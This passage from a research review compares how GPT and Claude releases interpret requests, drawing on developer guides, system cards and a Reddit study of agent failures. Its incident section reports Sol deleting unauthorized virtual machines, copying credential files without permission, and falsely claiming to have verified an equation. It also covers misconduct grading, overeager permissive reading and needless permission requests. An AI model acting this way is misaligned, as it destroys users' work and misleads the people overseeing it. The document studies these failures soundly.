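Preference training could broaden claims if the raters are models. In the study by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 preferred the broad generic wording of a finding far more often than people did. Using such a model as a rater might train an assistant to generalize, whereas using human raters might train it not to. None of the experiments described here tested this.

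Kou and colleagues found that longer reasoning made many models read "some" and "or" more literally. Developers often train reasoning by rewarding answers that a program can check. The program enforces only the conditions written into it, so this training could favour literal readings. But the study varied the amount of reasoning in each model, not its training, so it did not test this possibility.

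Researchers could test all three tendencies directly with OLMo-2's checkpoints. They could have the supervised, preference-trained and final versions each restate the same few hundred requests several times, then score every restatement for scope, caution and literal reading, counting changes in both directions. If the average change moved away from zero only after DPO, preference training would be the likely cause. If it was already away from zero after the supervised stage, the supervised examples or the base model would be more likely causes. To tell those two apart, researchers would again need a prompt that a base model can follow.

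## Reports from developers and users of deployed models

Outsiders can't run that test on GPT or Claude, but the companies behind those models publish guides for programmers on how a new model behaves and how to word prompts for it. They also publish reports on a model's safety tests, called *system cards*. Users share their own accounts, often after something has gone wrong.

### What developers can see

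A model's developer can run an old and a new model on the same private records of real work, which no outside researcher can do. When a guide describes a model as more literal than the last one, that is decent evidence of the direction of the change but poor evidence of its size, because guides rarely give rates. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* asks developers to treat advice about a named model as measured on that model, and to retest it before applying it to another.

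Guides also concentrate on behaviour that causes trouble, so they may never mention a tendency that bothers no customer. A document's purpose also affects how it describes a model. *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's launch announcement, calls the model "proactive". *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, also from Anthropic, warns developers that the model can add steps nobody requested.

System cards contain more numbers, but many are hard to compare between cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cautions that its misconduct grades are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

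Answer length is easier to compare, because a character is the same unit for every model. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the average answer grew by 45 per cent, from 2,904 characters with GPT-5 to 4,222 with GPT-5.1, then shrank to 2,645 with GPT-5.2 and 2,313 with GPT-5.5. Length also differed within the GPT-5.6 release, where Sol averaged 1,764 characters and Terra, the mid-priced model, averaged 2,285.

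### OpenAI's models from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI reports in *Using GPT-4.1* that it trained this 2025 model to follow instructions more closely and literally than its predecessors, which had inferred more of what users wanted. When the model did something unexpected, one firm, clear sentence was almost always enough to correct it. Adding three reminders to the prompt, including one to keep going until the problem was solved, raised the model's score on an internal coding test by close to 20 per cent and made it what OpenAI calls a much more "eager" agent.

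A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* instead recommended describing the desired result and the constraints. Detailed procedures carried over from older prompts can lead to "overly mechanical answers".

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes the model as better at inferring the user's underlying goal and how much work the user wants. Because the model can also be proactive and persistent, OpenAI advises developers to define which actions need approval. Its sample prompt requires confirmation before purchases, destructive actions, changes to outside systems and any large expansion of the task.

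OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* raises nearly the opposite concern. GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely and directly than earlier models, and when the user's intent is unclear, it may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. The sample prompts now encourage it to continue. One tells it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, so the user can see defaults that would otherwise go unstated.

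Brevity can make a restatement unclear. OpenAI warns that after a long task, Astra can carry shorthand from its reasoning, or from other agents, into its final answer. A reader who saw none of the earlier work may not understand that shorthand.

### How OpenAI measured overstepping

The evidence that GPT-5.6 oversteps more than GPT-5.5 comes from replays of coding sessions inside OpenAI. Researchers took partly finished sessions, some from GPT-5.5 and some from an early version of Sol, and had both models continue from the same points. A coding agent changes files as it works, so the researchers couldn't rerun the real tools safely. Another model imitated the tools, using the code as it stood at the time and a record of earlier responses. A monitor then graded any misconduct in each continuation from 0 to 4.

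Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Sol reached this grade more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size in live internal traffic. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low and has not seen Sol reach grade 4, which requires the behaviour to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

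The common starting points make this a better comparison than raw traffic, where staff might give the newer model harder jobs. The simulation was also fairly realistic. When a copy of Sol had to pick out the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

OpenAI's staff are unusual users, however, because they often run models at the highest reasoning settings. OpenAI suspects that Sol's persistence at those settings explains part of the increase, and it saw stronger effects with system prompts that emphasize persistence. The comparison is also one-sided, because a needless request for permission would hardly count as grade 3. OpenAI has a test for needless requests, but used it to check whether a monitor can detect them in the model's reasoning rather than to report how often Sol makes them.

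In replayed ChatGPT conversations, by contrast, Sol concealed uncertainty about 10 per cent less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented the work it had completed about 30 per cent less often. These differences met a lenient threshold for statistical significance, without correction for the number of behaviours tested. Even so, they are a reason not to treat the coding result as a general decline in honesty or restraint.

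The coding result is compatible with the benchmark of Xu and colleagues, in which teams of Sol agents took the fewest unauthorized actions even though Sol often lost the user's limit in handoffs. The benchmark didn't include GPT-5.5, so Sol could overstep more than its predecessor and still less than the other models tested. The benchmark's office tasks also came with working tools for every step, whereas the coding sessions contained obstacles, such as files that a job couldn't read. An agent has more reason to overstep when it can't finish a task by permitted means.

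### Permissive reading and overeagerness

OpenAI attributes models' misconduct in coding mainly to a mix of overeagerness to complete the task and overly permissive reading of instructions. In such a reading, the model treats an action as allowed unless the user has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it.

"More literal" and "broader" can both describe the same agent. A model that reads instructions permissively interprets a request broadly, to include whatever might serve its goal, but applies each prohibition only to the exact actions it names. If the user writes "don't email the customers", such a model might post the replies on the customers' account pages.

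An explicit prohibition should help when the model has treated the lack of one as permission. It should help less when the cause is overeagerness, because Sol sometimes worked around restrictions it already faced.

OpenAI also says it gave earlier models extra prompts to stop them overwriting users' work. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting without such cautious prompts, while also improving their autonomy. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites, and the two tied on a score that also required completing the task. OpenAI doesn't link this training change to the overstepping, but the change shows a developer deliberately adjusting the balance between caution and initiative.

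### Four cases

OpenAI published summaries of three incidents that its monitor found in internal traffic. In the first, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software), numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the summary. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work on machine 6, and it stopped after the user objected.

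In effect, Sol changed "delete these three machines" to "delete three machines". It left out the machines' names but kept the number, so a score based on how many machines the instruction covers would show no change. An agent that couldn't find the ten oldest complaints and answered ten others would make the same kind of mistake.

In the second incident, a user asked Sol to keep a data pipeline running and stated no limit on how to do it. When one remote job could not read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden stores of login credentials on the local machine, copied a file of access tokens and two other credential files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. The user had not authorized it to find or move credentials. Permissive reading explains this incident better than it explains the first, because in the first the user had specified exactly which virtual machines to delete.

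In the third case, which concerns a restatement of finished work, Sol edited an internal research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, though it knew it had not. When challenged, it found that the script had assigned the known answer instead of computing it. If a worker agent sent such a report to a lead agent, the lead agent would have no sign that the result was unchecked, and it could pass the result on as fact.

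The fourth case, cited by Xu and colleagues, is the deletion of a user's home directory in July 2026. The damage was similar to that in the first case. An investigator would need the brief that the agent received to find out whether a faulty restatement caused the deletion. The cases show details that a grade or category can leave out, such as whether the agent widened the goal, the means or the list of targets.

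### Anthropic's models from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic says Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 tend to overengineer by creating extra files, adding unnecessary layers of code and building in flexibility that nobody requested. Opus 4.6 also has a strong tendency to use worker agents, for example to explore code when a direct text search would be faster. Without guidance, it might delete files or post to external services before checking with the user.

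According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model reads prompts literally, particularly at low effort settings, which limit how much it thinks and does. It doesn't extend an instruction from one item to the next or infer requests that the user didn't make. For example, if a user asks for a new format in the first section of a document, the other sections may keep the old one. Prompts written for Opus 4.7 work well with Opus 4.8, so the older model may have read instructions similarly.

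A model that reads instructions literally may still fill in unspecified details with its own defaults, without telling the user. When the user doesn't specify a design, Opus 4.8 favours cream backgrounds, serif headings and terracotta accents, even though these suit a restaurant better than a hospital's software. Telling it "don't use cream" tends to make it switch to another fixed palette rather than vary its designs. GPT-4o behaved similarly when Jang and colleagues asked it for random numbers. Anthropic recommends having the model propose four different designs and letting the user choose. This works, which suggests that the model can produce designs it wouldn't choose by default.

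According to the guide, Opus 5 tends to expand on tasks. Its answers and the files it writes are longer than those of earlier Opus models, and lowering the effort setting doesn't reliably shorten the answers. It can also add steps or apply its own judgement about what the task should be, and it delegates more readily. Anthropic suggests an instruction to finish the task as asked instead of "quietly narrowing, widening, or transforming it". The guide describes only expansion as a tendency, although this instruction also covers narrowing.

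Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 can do both more and less than it was asked. The model occasionally drafts an email that nobody asked for or makes defensive backups of code, and it can elaborate more than a task needs, especially at high effort. Deep into a long session, it can also stop to ask for permission when it already has enough to proceed.

For later models, the most useful evidence is the list of differences in Anthropic's general guide. The entry for Opus 5.5 mentions effort, progress updates and refusals but not scope, length or literal reading, so Anthropic may have seen no change in the last three that called for new prompts. Fable 5.1 writes fewer progress updates than earlier models and uses less formatting. The entry for Fable 5.2 includes approvals, delegation and "caution that builds up". Sonnet, a cheaper line of models, may also have changed,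 since the entry for Sonnet 5 lists literal instruction following and the one for Sonnet 5.5 lists initiative and scope. Most of these entries only name topics, so apart from the phrase about caution, they don't show which way the behaviour changed.

### Reversals between releases

| Model | Tendency that the developer describes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Follows instructions more literally | Earlier GPT models |
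| GPT-5.6 | More concise, but goes beyond the user's intent more often | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | More concise; may wait for confirmation when intent is unclear | Earlier models, for concision only |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Add files, code and flexibility that nobody requested | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Reads instructions literally; infers no unstated requests | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5 | Occasional unrequested actions; rare needless pauses | Opus 4.8, for the guide as a whole |
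| Claude Opus 5 | Writes more; can widen the task | Earlier Opus models |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No change listed in scope, length or literal reading | Opus 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | "Caution that builds up" | Earlier models |

Within about a year, Anthropic used its guides to warn about unrequested additions, then about literal reading, and then about additions again. These reversals are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models have one built-in way of misreading requests. A bias that came mainly from human text should change slowly, because successive models train on much of the same text.

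Training choices are the most likely cause, but developers rarely confirm this. OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.1 to be more literal and GPT-5.6 to be more autonomous. For the other models in the table, the cause could also be a new base model or different default settings. The software around a model changes too. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. Differences in the product's behaviour before and after could therefore come from the prompt as well as the model.

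One possible explanation is overcorrection. A company might see one release doing too much, reward restraint in the next, and then find that the new release does too little. Fein and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for reward models that penalize padding. No developer has published evidence that overcorrection happened with scope or caution.

Customer demand could also lead several companies to change their models in the same way at the same time. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 came out within weeks of each other in mid-2026, when both companies were promoting agents that work for long periods without supervision, and both companies tell developers to set boundaries for them. If so, researchers who test many models from the same period could mistake a temporary trend in training for a permanent tendency.

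The guides also suggest that scope, length and caution need separate scores rather than a single scale from timid to bold. GPT-5.6 writes less than GPT-5.5 but oversteps more. Opus 5 can widen a task, but when a code review prompt asks only for serious problems, it may take that literally and report fewer bugs.

### When an old prompt meets a new model

The same words can produce different errors in different releases, as these examples from the guides show.

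| Instruction in the prompt | Model | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | GPT-5.6 | The answer is too brief |
| "Ask first", repeated several times | GPT-5.6 | It requests approval for safe, expected actions |
| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | It uses the tool too often |
| "Only report high-severity issues" | Opus 4.8 | It finds minor bugs but doesn't report them |
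| A required final check | Opus 5 | It checks its work more than necessary |

Developers often wrote such instructions to offset a weakness in an earlier model. If the instruction remains after the weakness is gone, it makes the new model overcorrect. Similarly, a lead agent's brief might suit one worker model but make another too cautious, even if it restates the user's request perfectly.

Explicit limits such as "wait for approval" do help, as the handoff experiments by Sun and colleagues showed, but having each supervisor in a chain of agents repeat them needs care. OpenAI advises developers to state each rule once, in one place. In a sample of its internal coding tests, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent and used 41 to 66 per cent fewer tokens. OpenAI treats these figures as a rough guide, and they don't show how much of the gain came from removing repeated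 rules.

### What users report on Reddit

Users see failures that developers' tests may miss, and they judge an agent by what they wanted from it. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts, dated January 2025 to June 2026, from eight Reddit communities about AI. They looked for cases where an agent handled a delegated task in a way the user didn't expect, excluding general complaints and cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the task.

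The researchers read posts themselves to build a set of categories, then used GPT-5.1 to search for missing ones. The resulting set, MANDATE, has 23 categories. GPT-5.1 then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. This table lists the categories closest to the tendencies under study.

| What the agent did | Reported failures | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
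| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 763 | 11.5% |
| Worked outside the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Stopped before finishing | 301 | 4.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Expressed more certainty than it should have | 237 | 3.6% |
| Planned work that the user didn't expect | 117 | 1.8% |
| Asked for permission or input needlessly | 81 | 1.2% |
| Exceeded its authority when delegating | 42 | 0.6% |

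Few of these categories show whether a restatement went wrong. When an agent departs from a plan the user approved, the plan may have been a good restatement that the agent then failed to follow, as in Kruthof's experiment with research proposals. An ignored instruction could make the work broader or narrower. The set has no category for excessive hedging and none specifically for narrowed scope, although stopping early is close to the latter.

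Acting without permission and asking for it needlessly are opposite errors, so comparing how often they occur can show which way agents tend to err. Users reported the first about 3.4 times as often as the second. If people were equally likely to post about both, this would be good evidence that agents tend to err by acting without permission.

Users are probably less likely to post about a needless question than about an unauthorized step. In a follow-up survey, 73 experienced users rated the seriousness of different failures from 1 to 5, and needless questions averaged only 1.93, one of the lowest scores. If agents made both errors equally often, but 1 in 100 users posted about an unauthorized step and only 1 in 340 about a needless question, the posts would show the same 3.4-to-1 imbalance.

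### Why posts can't show how common a failure is

The 4,367 posts are 2.7 per cent of the 163,487, but this isn't a failure rate for agents, because many posts don't describe a delegated task and nobody knows how many tasks users completed without posting. The researchers also set the classifier to avoid false alarms, which meant it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found. Mittal and colleagues therefore used the posts to identify kinds of failure and the survey to estimate how many users had experienced each kind.

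Each participant judged five categories of failure with the help of short, realistic scenarios. How many participants had experienced a failure was almost unrelated to how often it was reported on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03). For example, 15 of 17 participants had seen an agent agree with a user against the evidence, while 1 of 14 had seen one expose private information. On Reddit, exposed information accounted for more failures (163) than unwarranted agreement (90).

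Participants' memories were no more reliable. Before seeing any scenarios, participants described a failure they had experienced, but only 36 of the 73 described a specific one that fitted the researchers' definition. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later judged that category had experienced it.

Participants also tended to rate the failures they considered most serious as the hardest to notice. Silent defaults may go unreported because users don't notice them. For example, if a lead agent mistakes a novel for a song and the worker returns a plausible year, the user may never learn of the mistake.

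The survey has limits too. Between 14 and 17 people judged each category, and more than three quarters of the participants worked in software engineering or research. Participants reported whether they had ever experienced a failure, so one failure a year counts the same as one every day.

In the posts, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent of all reported failures between the start and end of the period. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions while users gave them larger jobs. But the share could have fallen just because reports of agents running endlessly or wasting resources increased. The collection ends just before GPT-5.6 was released, so it can't show whether users noticed the overstepping that OpenAI measured.

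Participants who had experienced a failure most often responded by changing their instructions. When an agent had exceeded its authority, participants also proposed restricting its permissions. One participant discarded all of an agent's changes and redid the small repair by hand. That person now writes explicit limits on scope and reads the changes before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary.
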